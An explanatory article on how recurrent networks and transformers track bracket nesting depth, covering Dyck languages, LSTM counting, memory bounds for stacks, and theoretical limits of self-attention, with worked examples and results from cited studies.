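# How sequential models track nesting depth, and what this means for long reasoning

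## Brackets, stacks and nesting depth

Nesting means that one thing begins and ends inside another. Brackets nest in an equation, clauses in a sentence, function calls in a program and subgoals in a plan. In each case, whatever opened last must close first. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents, have to apply this rule when they read code, follow a long argument or use software tools. Whether they apply it correctly depends on how they track what is still open.

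Take tool calls. A tool call is a request that a language model writes so that an outside program will run some function and return the result. Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2024), in *NESTFUL*, a collection of more than 1,800 test problems for such calls, include a question about an artist with a square poster 3.4 feet on a side. The artist wants to paint a circle that takes up half the poster's area. What is its radius? As a single expression, the calls that answer it are

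```
sqrt(divide(divide(square_area(3.4), 2), pi))
```

Reading from the left, the square root comes first, but it cannot run yet because its input is a division. That division needs the result of another division, which needs the area of the square. When 3.4 appears, four calls are open and none has a result. The area call then returns 11.56, which goes to the inner division, the most recently opened of the remaining calls. The inner division gives 5.78, the outer one about 1.84, and the square root 1.3564 feet. A model that lost track of the order and took the root before dividing by pi would get 0.77.

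In the benchmark itself, models list the calls from innermost to outermost and label each result so that later calls can refer to it. These labels partly replace the brackets. But the question asks for the radius, which the outermost call returns, so the model still has to work back from the radius to the side of the poster before it can write the first call.

Nested calls do not always form a chain. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) points out that two independent calls may both feed a third, so the number of calls can differ from the depth of the nesting. In *NesTools*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2024) put a tool that needs no earlier result at depth 1, and a tool that uses another tool's result one level deeper than that tool. The poster problem has four calls and depth 4, while adding the areas of two squares takes three calls but has a depth of only 2.

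### Depth, stack and stack top

Much of the research uses brackets because they have nesting without arithmetic. The nesting depth at any point in a sequence is the number of items opened but not yet closed, which equals the number of openers minus the number of closers so far. A stack is a memory in which the last item stored is the first removed. Programmers call storing an item a push and removing it a pop. The stack top is the most recently opened item that is still open.

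Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, illustrate depth with the string `([{}])`. Token by token, it goes like this:

| Token | Operation | Stack afterwards (top at the right) | Nesting depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | push | `( ` | 1 |
| `[` | push | `( [` | 2 |
| `{` | push | `( [ {` | 3 |
| `}` | matches `{`, pop | `( [` | 2 |
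| `]` | matches `[`, pop | `(` | 1 |
| `)` | matches `(`, pop | empty | 0 |

The depth is the height of the stack. It leaves out which brackets are in the stack and in what order.

With only one type of bracket, this loss does no harm because every item in the stack is the same. A counter is then enough. It goes up by one for each opener and down by one for each closer, and the string is balanced if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero.

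Counting depth is not enough when there are two types of bracket. The string `([)]` has depths 1, 2, 1, 0. It passes the count because it never drops below zero and ends at zero, but its brackets are nested incorrectly. A stack detects the error at the third token, where a round closer arrives while a square opener is on top. Separate counters for each type miss it, since the round count runs 1, 1, 0, 0 and the square count runs 0, 1, 1, 0. The strings that pass this separate-counter test form a language called Shuffle-2, which *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) uses alongside ordinary brackets. Shuffle-2 includes `([)]` but excludes `])[(`, where the closers come too early. After the prefix `([`, it permits either closer next, while correct nesting permits only the square one.

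Choosing different counters would not solve the problem. Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, explains why by counting memory states. For any fixed number of counters, the number of distinguishable memory states grows polynomially with the length of the string, but two or more bracket types require exponentially many. For example, twenty openers of two types can come in 2²⁰ orders, a little over a million, and each order needs its own sequence of closers. A depth counter has the value 20 for all of them, and one counter per type sorts them into only 21 groups.

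### Dyck languages

A formal language, in this field, is just a set of strings. Dyck-k is the set of all correctly nested strings over k types of bracket. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, write it as a one-line grammar:

X → ε | ⟨ᵢ X ⟩ᵢ X

Here ε is the empty string and i is any of the k types. A correct string is either empty or consists of an opener, a correct string, the matching closer and another correct string, in that order. For example, `([{}])` belongs to Dyck-3, but `([)]` does not belong to any Dyck language.

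Dyck-(k,D) is the set of strings in Dyck-k whose nesting depth never exceeds D. (Hewitt and colleagues, who introduced it, write m for the bound.) So `([{}])` is in Dyck-(3,3) but not in Dyck-(3,2). The bound means that only finitely many stacks can occur. With two bracket types and a maximum depth of 3 there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 of them, and a machine with a fixed memory can tell 15 cases apart. On unbounded Dyck-2, any such machine fails at some depth. Another question for a trained model is depth generalization, meaning correct behaviour on nesting deeper than any seen in training.

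Every context-free language can be built from a Dyck language. Context-free languages are those that a grammar like the one above can define, and they cover much of the syntax of programming languages. If each step of a grammar gets its own pair of brackets, a derivation becomes a correctly nested string, which a filter with finite memory can check for steps that do not fit together. Replacing each bracket with the text it stands for, or with nothing, then produces the strings of the original language. Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger published this theorem in 1959, and *Chomsky-Schützenberger Representation Theorem* (Roos, 2025) gives a machine-checked proof.

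### How deeply people nest

Centre-embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another, bears on whether a depth limit is a fair model of human language or merely a convenience for theorists. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, gives the example "The report that the senators that the journalist interviewed criticised", after which the reader has to choose between "was" and "were". Each subject acts like an opening bracket and each verb like a closing one. After "journalist", three subjects still need verbs. "Interviewed" goes with "journalist" and "criticised" with "senators", so the next verb has to agree with "report".

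People rarely write like this. Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 genuine cases of multiple centre-embedding from seven European languages, including Latin. The deepest had three levels, and the construction was practically absent from speech. Karlsson also found no sentences in which both embedded clauses are relative clauses missing their object, as they are in Boman's example. Such sentences are therefore useful as a test but unrepresentative of the text a model processes.

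A larger study, *On the Distribution of Deep Clausal Embeddings* (Blasi, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019), found no sharp cutoff at any depth, but its measure of depth overstates how many unfinished clauses a reader has to keep track of. The study used automatic parsers on Wikipedia and news text in 17 languages, and found that embedding became gradually rarer with depth, with a long tail. Some of the deepest cases were errors, such as badly processed tables. More importantly, the study did not separate centre-embedding from tail embedding, where the inner clause comes at the end and leaves nothing to finish. It counts "the girl who likes cars that run fast has arrived" as depth 2, but by the time the reader reaches "run", "likes" has already appeared, and of the two outer clauses only the girl's still lacks its verb.

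Even tail embedding has soft limits. According to *Multiple final embedding of clauses*, which draws on English, Finnish, German and Swedish text, writers avoid going beyond three levels in simple styles and five in complex ones, though no grammatical rule stops them. A small D therefore looks reasonable for sentences. Programs and plans have no comparable limit, since a machine may produce the nesting and no human needs to follow it.

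### Four tasks that look alike

Experiments on nesting ask models for quite different things, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

Recognition is the task of deciding whether a whole string belongs to a language such as Dyck-2. Every closing bracket must match an opening one, so a single error near the beginning makes the string invalid, even if the rest is correct.

Predicting the next closing bracket is less demanding. The model receives a correct beginning, such as `([{}`, and has to name the closing bracket that fits, which depends only on the top of the stack. In ordinary next-token prediction, a new opening bracket may also be possible, and theorists use a stricter definition to cover this. Hewitt and colleagues say that a model generates a language if, for some fixed threshold above zero, the language consists of exactly those strings in which the model gives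 every token at least that probability. They apply the threshold to each token because the probability of a whole string shrinks towards zero as the string grows.

Reporting the nesting depth is a different task from choosing the next closing bracket, because neither answer determines the other. The prefixes `((` and `([` have the same depth but need different closing brackets, while `[` and `([` have different depths but need the same one. Researchers can ask a model for the depth directly or train a probe, a small model that reads a quantity from a network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present. Testing whether the network's output depends on that information requires an intervention, in which researchers change the network's internals and check what it then does.

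Computing the value of a nested expression also requires arithmetic, so each open item needs a partial result as well as a type. Complexity theorists believe the general problem is harder than matching brackets. A model can match every bracket in the poster problem and still divide wrongly. It can also choose the wrong function or pass along the wrong intermediate result, two of the errors that *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* lists. The nesting may not be visible in the question. In one test from *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), the question is `bell(4)`, and the nesting is in the definitions, where `bell` calls `door` and `door` calls `lamp`.

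Accuracy can vary a lot with the choice of task. Sharma and colleagues trained small transformers on Dyck-(20,10) and measured 98.2 to 100 per cent accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) trained networks to judge whole strings of the much smaller language Dyck-(2,3). Their transformers averaged 70 per cent, where random guessing would give about 50, and their simple recurrent networks reached 95.

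The comparison is imperfect because Butoi and colleagues trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500, whereas Sharma and colleagues tested on strings like those in training. But some of the gap probably does come from the task. Butoi and colleagues made many of their incorrect strings by making a few random edits to correct ones, and the transformer did worst on strings that were only one or two edits away from a correct one. A model that only predicts closing brackets after correct beginnings never has to classify such strings.

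### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a state of fixed size from step to step. In its simplest form the update is

hₜ = σ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

where xₜ is a vector for the current token, hₜ is the new state, W, U and b are numbers set by training, and σ is a function that squeezes each entry into a fixed range. The network computes its next prediction from the state. The LSTM (long short-term memory), a widely used variant, adds gates that control how much of the old state to keep and how much new material to let in. Either way, whatever the network will need later about its open brackets has to fit into the state.

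A transformer keeps a separate vector for every position. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer as a sequence of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, lets a position read information from across the sequence, though in a language model it can read only from itself and earlier positions. Attention computes a query for the reading position, and a key and a value for each position it can read from. The reading position receives an average of the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. A layer usually has several attention heads, which run this procedure in parallel with different queries, keys and values. The second part, a feed-forward network, works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the position's vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

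A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it produces one next-token prediction. The number of layers stays the same however deeply the input is nested. To produce longer text, the system appends the chosen token to the input and runs another forward pass. In written reasoning, also called chain of thought, the model uses this loop to write intermediate steps before its answer, and later passes can use those steps. As Boman notes, the steps may also go unused or be wrong.

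*Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) contrasts how the two architectures store information. A transformer maintains N vectors for an input of N tokens, while a recurrent model updates one hidden state. A transformer therefore still has every opening bracket available when a closing bracket is due, and its difficulty is finding the right one among many that have already been closed. A recurrent network has to maintain the equivalent of a stack as it processes the input.

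A network may not learn to do everything it could do with ideal weights. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) proved that suitably built transformers can recognise Dyck-(k,D) for any k and D. But the best of the transformers that Butoi and colleagues trained on Dyck-(2,3) classified only 82 per cent of the test strings correctly.

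## Recurrent networks: counting depth and storing a bounded stack

Most of what researchers know about how recurrent networks process brackets dates from 2018 to 2020, when these networks were still common in language processing. Their fixed-size state limits how deep a stack they can hold. Transformers have since become more common, but some newer language models use recurrent layers again, and these layers have the same memory limits.

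### How an LSTM counts

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, showed that an LSTM can count with a single entry of its memory. Besides the hidden state h, from which it computes its predictions, an LSTM has a cell state c, which changes at each token according to

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · c̃ₜ

The forget gate f and the input gate i are numbers between 0 and 1, and the candidate c̃ lies between −1 and 1. All three depend on the current token and the previous hidden state. Each entry of c follows this rule separately, and the settings of its gates determine what happens to it:

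| Operation | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one | 1 | 1 | 1 | c + 1 |
| Subtract one | 1 | 1 | −1 | c − 1 |
| Keep | 1 | 0 | any | c |
| Reset | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |

If opening brackets add one and closing brackets subtract one, the entry equals the nesting depth, going through 1, 2, 1, 0 on the string `(())`. The network then computes its hidden state as oₜ · tanh(cₜ), where o is a third gate and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Because tanh maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 0.76, the output can easily separate an empty stack from a non-empty one. That is enough for Dyck-1, where a closing bracket is legal whenever the depth is above zero. Larger counts are harder to distinguish, since tanh maps depths 5 and 6 to 0.99991 and 0.99999.

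The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler relative of the LSTM without a separate cell state. Its update is

hₜ = zₜ · hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) · h̃ₜ

where z is a gate and the candidate h̃ again lies between −1 and 1. The two weights always sum to one, so the new value falls somewhere between the old value and the candidate. An LSTM can keep all of its old value and add a full 1 on top. A GRU has to give up some of the old value to take in anything new, and its state never leaves the range from −1 to 1.

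A GRU could store a count in that range by using small steps, but at finite precision the range contains only finitely many distinct numbers. The gates would also have to stay at exact intermediate values. The LSTM's counter only needs its gates to be saturated, meaning that large enough inputs have pushed them to the ends of their ranges. Simple recurrent networks with a tanh function have the same problem as GRUs. Those with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, can count without limit but are hard to train.

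Weiss and colleagues then trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten hidden units to recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, which is equivalent to recognising n opening brackets followed by n closing ones. After training on n up to 100, the LSTM was correct up to n = 256. The GRU accepted strings with one b too many once n passed 38, even though this was within its training range. The LSTM eventually failed because its gates did not quite saturate. A counter that adds 0.99 for each a but subtracts 0.98 for each b works on short strings, but on long ones the difference builds up until the count is wrong.

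### From one bracket type to two

In the strings of a's and b's, the count rises once and falls once, but in ordinary bracket strings it can rise and fall many times. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks could learn to track this changing count in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*. At each token, the network had to predict every bracket that could legally come next, and a string counted as correct only if all these predictions were right. For Dyck-1, they trained networks with three hidden units on 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols, then tested them on 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 symbols. They ran similar tests on Dyck-2, Shuffle-2 and Shuffle-6, which extends Shuffle-2 to six bracket types. The table gives the median percentage of long strings correct over ten runs.

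| Language | Simple recurrent network | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 7.19 | 84.38 | 100 |
| Shuffle-2 | 2.75 | 93.12 | 99.35 |
| Shuffle-6 | 0.15 | 85.14 | 98.14 |
| Dyck-2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The LSTM's results on Shuffle-2 and Dyck-2 make a good comparison because both experiments used the same grammar to generate strings, networks with four hidden units, and training sets of the same size. Only the required answers differed, because Shuffle-2 lets different types of bracket cross. An LSTM with two hidden units learned Shuffle-2, but on Dyck-2 the best LSTM scored only 48.24 per cent on new strings no longer than those in training.

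Plots of the cell states supported the counting explanation. In an LSTM trained on Shuffle-6, six of the eight cells rose and fell with the depths of the six bracket types. For Dyck-1, one hidden unit was enough. A four-unit LSTM learned to predict the final closing bracket of Dyck-2 strings perfectly, which is much easier than predicting the legal continuations at every position.

Simple recurrent networks can do better on Dyck-1 than these results suggest. *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) reports that five of them, trained at length 16, averaged 98.8 per cent at length 64. This measure may be more lenient than requiring a correct prediction at every token.

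### Where learned counters drift

Perfect accuracy at length 100 does not mean that an LSTM has learned to count exactly. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, repeated the Dyck-1 experiment with one-cell networks and got the same near-perfect LSTM results up to length 100. They then tried strings of 1,000 symbols. None of the ten LSTMs got any string right, and on average their first error came at about token 917. The GRUs first failed at about token 473. The only network to get any strings right was one of the ReLU networks, at 4 per cent.

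To diagnose the errors, El-Naggar and colleagues used strings such as 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones. The LSTMs mostly failed a little before the end, as if the count had reached zero too soon. A leaking forget gate would have this effect. If the gate were at 0.9999 instead of 1, each bracket's contribution to the count would shrink slightly at every later step. The opening brackets come first, so their contributions would shrink more than those of the closing brackets, and the count would reach zero after about 476 of the 500 closing brackets. At length 100, the same leak would be too small to matter.

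Training for longer did not solve this. The LSTMs' losses fell more and more slowly, and El-Naggar and colleagues rarely found saturated gates. Linear recurrent networks, which have no squashing function in their update, also came close to meeting the conditions for exact counting but did not fully meet them, according to *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023).

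A test can also be too easy to show whether a network counts at all. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, trained LSTMs to accept or reject whole strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. One of the languages consists of strings of n a's, then n b's, then n c's. The LSTMs averaged 99.3 per cent accuracy on this language when the incorrect examples were random strings, but only 74.4 per cent when they were near misses, such as strings with one a too few and one b too many.

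Dave and colleagues also froze the recurrent weights at their random starting values and trained only the final classifier. These networks had no learned counter, yet they averaged 93.1 per cent against random strings and 74.5 per cent against near misses, the harder test. Training the recurrent weights made no difference to the average on near misses, although the best fully trained LSTM reached 87.5 per cent. On Dyck-1, with incorrect strings made by editing correct ones, fully trained LSTMs averaged 82.9 per cent. Suzgun and colleagues got much higher scores with shorter test strings that contained no errors to detect.

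### How much memory a stack needs

Better training could in principle fix a leaking counter, but it cannot give a network enough memory for unlimited nesting with two types of bracket. To follow Dyck-(k,D), a network needs a different state for every possible stack. The 15 stacks of Dyck-(2,3) fit into four bits. In general there are 1 + k + k² + … + kᴰ stacks, which take about D · log₂(k) bits, so each extra level of nesting adds about log₂(k) bits.

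A counter for depths up to D needs only about log₂(D) bits. According to Merrill's analysis, an LSTM with fully saturated gates can store a counter but not an unbounded stack, because its memory in bits grows only logarithmically with the string's length.

Hewitt and colleagues proved that the requirement applies to every update rule when the depth is bounded. A network with d hidden units of p bits each can be in at most 2ᵈᵖ states. If two different full stacks led to the same state, the network would make the same predictions for both whenever the later input was the same. Closing brackets can remove matching items from the top of both stacks until the top items differ. The two stacks then require different closing brackets, but the network makes the same prediction for both, so it must be wrong for at least one. Each full stack therefore needs its own state. There are kᴰ full stacks, so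 2ᵈᵖ must be at least kᴰ, and d must be at least D · log₂(k) / p.

This proof assumes that p is fixed, so even a counter has a maximum value, whereas Weiss and colleagues treat an LSTM's counter as unbounded. The difference hardly matters for counting, since the standard 32-bit floating-point format can represent every whole number up to about 16.7 million exactly, but it matters much more for stacks.

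### Push and pop inside the network

Hewitt and colleagues also showed how to build networks that come within a constant factor of this minimum. Their LSTM divides the cell state into D slots, each with room for one open bracket. The bottom of the stack is in slot 1, the next item in slot 2, and so on. The whole stack stays in the cell state, while the output gate lets only the top slot through to the hidden state. The network can read from the hidden state which bracket is on top and how many slots are full.

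A push leaves every forget gate at 1, so the old stack carries over unchanged. The candidate offers the new bracket to all the slots at once, but the input gate opens only for the first free slot, just after the top. A pop closes the input gate and sets the forget gate to 0 for the top slot and the empty slots beyond it, which erases the top item. With a maximum depth of 3, the string `([](` goes like this:

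| Token | What the gates do | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Visible in the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | write to slot 1 | `(` | empty | empty | `(` in slot 1 |
| `[` | write to slot 2 | `(` | `[` | empty | `[` in slot 2 |
| `]` | erase slot 2 | `(` | empty | empty | `(` in slot 1 |
| `(` | write to slot 2 | `(` | `(` | empty | `(` in slot 2 |

The output layer then needs only three rules. It assigns high probability to a closing bracket if the matching opening bracket is visible in the hidden state, to an opening bracket if the last slot is empty, and to the end of the string if all the slots are empty.

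A simple recurrent network has no gates and multiplies its state by the same matrix W for every token. Hewitt and colleagues work around this by keeping the top of the stack in slot 1 and doubling the memory. At each step, W computes two versions of the stack, one with every item moved down to make room for a new item, and the other with every item moved up to remove the top item. The current token then adds a large negative number to the version that does not apply, and the squashing function turns that version into zeros. At the next step, the network adds the two halves, and because one half is all zeros, the sum is the current stack.

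The last step is to fit k bracket types into about log₂(k) units per slot. Each type gets a binary code, which is stored together with its opposite, so that 01 becomes 0110 and 11 becomes 1100. The opposite is needed because the output layer can only take weighted sums, so a detector for the single 1 in 01 would respond just as strongly to 11. With the longer codes, the detector for 0110 matches two 1s in its own code and only one in 1100. With a few more units to keep the sums in range, the LSTM needs 3D⌈log₂ k⌉ − D hidden units and the simple network needs twice as many, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

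The LSTM needs 150 hidden units for 100,000 bracket types, roughly the size of a large vocabulary, and a maximum depth of 3. A construction that gives each possible stack its own unit would need about 10²⁰ units.

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether LSTMs can learn to use so little memory by training networks of exactly the size given by their formula, with 2, 8, 32 and 128 bracket types and maximum depths of 3 and 5. After 20 million tokens of training, the error in predicting closing brackets was below one in 10,000 in every case, on strings up to twice as long as any in training. With 128 bracket types and a depth of 5, there are 128⁵ possible full stacks, about 34 billion, so the training data could have included only a tiny fraction of them. The network must have learned something more general than a list of stacks, though not necessarily the arrangement of slots in the proof. The experiment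 did not test nesting deeper than in training.

### A whole stack in one number

Another way to store a stack is to encode all of it in a single number that gains digits as the stack grows. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag used this method in the early 1990s, before the LSTM, to prove that a recurrent network with unlimited precision can do anything a computer can. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, adapted it to networks that read one token per step and proved that a recurrent network with ReLUs can imitate any deterministic machine with a finite memory and a stack, including one that recognises Dyck-2.

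For two types of bracket, let b be 0 for a round bracket and 1 for a square one. If v is the number that holds the stack, then:

- push: v becomes v/4 + b/2 + 1/4
- pop: v becomes 4v − 2b − 1
- top: 4v − 2, with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1

An empty stack is stored as 0. Pushing a round bracket gives 0.25, pushing a square one on top of it gives 0.8125, and pushing another round one gives 0.453125. To read the top, the network computes 4 × 0.453125 − 2, which is negative and so counts as 0, meaning a round bracket. Popping that bracket returns the value to 0.8125.

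In base 4, the three numbers are 0.1, 0.31 and 0.131. Each round bracket is a 1, each square bracket is a 3, and the top of the stack comes first. A push moves the digits one place to the right and a pop moves them back. The digits 0 and 2 never appear, so the possible values have gaps between them, like the Cantor set that gives the encoding its name. In decimal, a stack with a round bracket on top lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and one with a square bracket on top lies between 0.75 and 1.

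The top is therefore easy to read at any depth, but the bottom becomes harder to preserve with every push. Two stacks of 15 items that differ only in the bottom one have encodings less than two billionths apart. Each pop also multiplies any rounding error by four, so by the time the bottom item returns to the top, the error may have made it unreadable. Weiss and colleagues estimated that about 15 pushes use up the precision of a 32-bit number. The encoding takes two binary digits per item, so it is still subject to the memory requirement that Hewitt and colleagues proved, but it meets that requirement with more digits instead of the additional units they use.

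### What training finds when depth is bounded

If precision limits depth rather than length, a trained LSTM should handle longer strings that do not nest more deeply. Bhattamishra and colleagues tested this on the same kind of task that Suzgun and colleagues used, again with 10,000 training strings of 2 to 50 symbols. In one version, depth was unrestricted, so longer strings could also be deeper. In another, no training or test string went deeper than 10. The table gives the percentage of strings on which LSTMs got every prediction right.

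| Language | Any depth, length 52–100 | Depth up to 10, length 52–100 | Depth up to 10, length 102–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | 75.1 | 99.6 | 96.0 |
| Dyck-3 | 54.0 | 96.3 | 89.5 |
| Dyck-4 | 50.7 | 95.1 | 87.0 |

Greater length alone lowered the recurrent networks' scores somewhat, particularly with more bracket types, but much less than greater length and depth together. Length affected transformers more. Their score on bounded Dyck-2 fell to 36.3 per cent in the longest group, possibly because those positions never appeared in training.

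Bhattamishra and colleagues also tested whether the models generalize to greater depths. They kept all strings between 2 and 100 symbols long, trained the models on depths up to 15 and tested them on depths 16 to 20. The LSTMs got gradually worse with each extra level, and the transformers did somewhat better on this test.

The LSTMs got 99.5 per cent of unrestricted Dyck-2 strings right when the strings were no longer than those in training. Suzgun and colleagues had reported a median of about 31 per cent. Bhattamishra and colleagues attribute the difference to a wider search for good training settings. Their scores are also averages over the five best settings, so they show what careful tuning can achieve more than how a typical run performs. They note that LSTMs with eight hidden units also succeeded, but Suzgun and colleagues had used only four for this language, so network size may explain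 part of the gap.

As a further check, they started a trained LSTM from an empty string and followed every continuation it classified as legal. Up to length 10, this produced all 1,619 correct Dyck-2 strings and no others. Strings this short can nest at most five deep.

They then used probes to look for the stack inside the network. A small feed-forward network predicted the depth from the cell state of a trained LSTM with 100 per cent accuracy, where a string counted as correct only if the depth was right at every token. Ten linear classifiers, one for each position in the stack, could also identify the individual open brackets from the hidden state, even on strings up to three times as long as those in training.

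Training the classifiers and the LSTM together weakens the evidence about individual brackets. The training objective rewarded the LSTM for making its stack easy for the classifiers to read, and an LSTM that learned only to predict brackets might store them differently or not store all of them. Bhattamishra and colleagues also did not change the stored values to test whether the predictions would change to match. They concluded that the exact mechanism remained unclear.

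### Newer nonlinear networks

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the link between precision and stacks more exact for recurrent networks whose update is itself a small nonlinear network. If the number of digits of precision can grow in proportion to some power of the input length, one layer can hold several stacks, each in a single number, and can imitate any computer program. If the number of digits grows only with the logarithm of the length, the layer can still imitate a machine with a fixed number of counters.

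Even the weaker version can solve problems that transformers and linear recurrent networks probably cannot, if some widely held conjectures in complexity theory are true. One such problem is to decide whether a path runs from a given start to a given target in a network of one-way links, where each point has at most one link leading out. The links come in an order that lets a recurrent network follow the path in one reading, storing only the current point. Merrill and colleagues trained several kinds of model on examples with up to 100 points. The nonlinear recurrent network stayed almost perfect on examples with up to 300 points, while the others became much worse.

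Nonlinear recurrent networks are slow to train, however, because they must finish processing each token before starting the next, whereas a transformer processes a whole training text at once. Merrill and colleagues estimate that, even with ideal parallel hardware, nonlinear recurrence would take 16 to 20 times as many sequential steps as a transformer on texts of 64,000 to a million tokens.

Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *M²RNN* that the older networks also fell behind at language modelling because their states were too small. Updating a state of 1,024 numbers in a simple recurrent network takes a matrix of more than a million weights. Their M²RNN layer arranges 1,024 numbers in a 64-by-16 grid and updates them with a matrix of only 256 weights. They used these layers alongside attention in language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Replacing one existing recurrent layer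 with an M²RNN layer improved accuracy about as much as replacing them all, and slowed training by at most 6 per cent.

A larger state has room for a deeper stack, but tests of the newer networks have mostly used longer sequences rather than deeper nesting. Mishra and colleagues trained their network on sequences of 128 steps to track the order of three objects as they change places. Both it and a GRU were still at least 99.5 per cent accurate at 512 steps. The GRU's result does not contradict what Weiss and colleagues found about GRUs and counting, because three objects have only six possible orders however long the sequence is. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) uses brackets and increases the length from 40 tokens in training to 2,560 in testing, but keeps the maximum depth at five.

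## Transformers: what one forward pass can match

A transformer does not have to fit the whole stack into one state, but it must match the brackets in a fixed number of layers. A 2020 proof shows that transformers cannot handle Dyck-2 on long inputs, while a 2021 proof shows that two layers are enough for Dyck-(k,D), whatever the number of bracket types and the depth limit. Both proofs are sound, and their conclusions differ because they make different assumptions about attention, precision and depth.

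### Brackets with no effect on the answer

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2020) studied transformers whose weights, layers and heads stay fixed as the input grows. The transformer reads a string followed by an end marker and classifies the string from the vector at the last position.

The stronger result is about hard attention, in which a head reads only from the position with the highest score instead of averaging over many. This is a simplification, although trained heads often concentrate on one or a few positions. Hahn proved that for any such transformer, one can fix a small share of the input symbols so that the output depends on only a few of the symbols left free, however long the input is. The fixed symbols are ones that attract the highest scores. Heads in the first layer then have only a few positions they could read from, so each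 vector they produce depends on only a few free symbols. Repeating this step for every layer extends the limit to the output.

For brackets, the proof starts with a long string whose first fifth is all opening brackets and whose last fifth is all closing ones, then fixes up to another tenth of the symbols as the theorem requires. The remaining symbols can still be chosen so that the string is balanced. Reversing any single bracket then unbalances it. If that bracket has no effect on the output, the transformer gives the same answer for both strings, so one answer is wrong. The argument needs only one type of bracket, so it rules out recognizing Dyck-1 as well as Dyck-2.

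A transformer with hard attention can recognise some patterns in strings of any length. Weiss and colleagues tested counting in recurrent networks with strings of n a's followed by n b's, but a transformer can recognise these strings without counting. One head finds the last position, which gives the midpoint, and another searches for a b in the first half or an a in the second. This works because one misplaced letter is enough to reject the string. In a bracket string, other brackets can usually make up for an unexpected one, so the transformer has to take nearly all of them into account.

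### One token in a long input

Real transformers use soft attention, which gives every position some weight. For this case, Hahn assumes that attention scores stay within fixed limits and the other operations are Lipschitz-continuous, meaning they can enlarge a change in their input by at most a fixed factor.

Suppose that all scores lie between −A and A. In an input of n tokens, one token gets the most weight when its own score is A and all the others are −A. Its weight is then

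e^A / (e^A + (n − 1)e^(−A)), which is at most e^(2A) / (n − 1)

If one token before the last position changes, the vector at that position may change a lot. Every other position receives the change through attention, multiplied by a weight of at most e^(2A) / (n − 1), and the feed-forward network enlarges the result by no more than a constant factor. In the next layer, the changed position again contributes an amount proportional to 1/n, and the other positions contribute an average of changes that are already that small. After a fixed number of layers, the vector at the last position has moved by at most a constant divided by n, so doubling the input length halves this bound.

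In Dyck-2, a single token can decide which closing bracket comes next. When a long prefix ends with a closing bracket but still has a bracket open, switching the type of the most recent unclosed bracket reverses the correct choice between `)` and `]` but barely changes the transformer's output. The transformer therefore gives almost the same probabilities in both cases, and its loss averages about one bit per choice, about the same as guessing. Hahn shows that when a simple random grammar generates the strings, such prefixes remain common at every length, so the average loss stays above the optimum by a fixed amount.

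This rules out confident predictions on arbitrarily long inputs, but a transformer could still choose correctly every time by giving the right bracket a probability of 50.1 per cent and the wrong one 49.9 per cent. Hahn could not prove a limit on accuracy, and notes that doing so for logical formulas would settle a long-open problem in complexity theory. The result also sets no limit at any particular length, since for any maximum length there is a transformer that makes no mistakes up to it. Its layers, heads or weights may have to grow as the maximum does.

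At practical lengths, the most weight one token can get depends heavily on A. With scores between −1 and 1, one token among 1,001 can get at most 0.7 per cent of the weight. With scores between −5 and 5, it can get up to 96 per cent, or up to 18 per cent among 100,001 tokens.

### Accuracy without confidence

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a transformer that always correctly decides whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, but almost always with low confidence. Changing any one bit changes the answer to this problem, called parity, so Hahn's argument applies. Nested negation poses the same problem, because a statement inside many layers of "it is not true that" keeps its truth value only if the number of layers is even.

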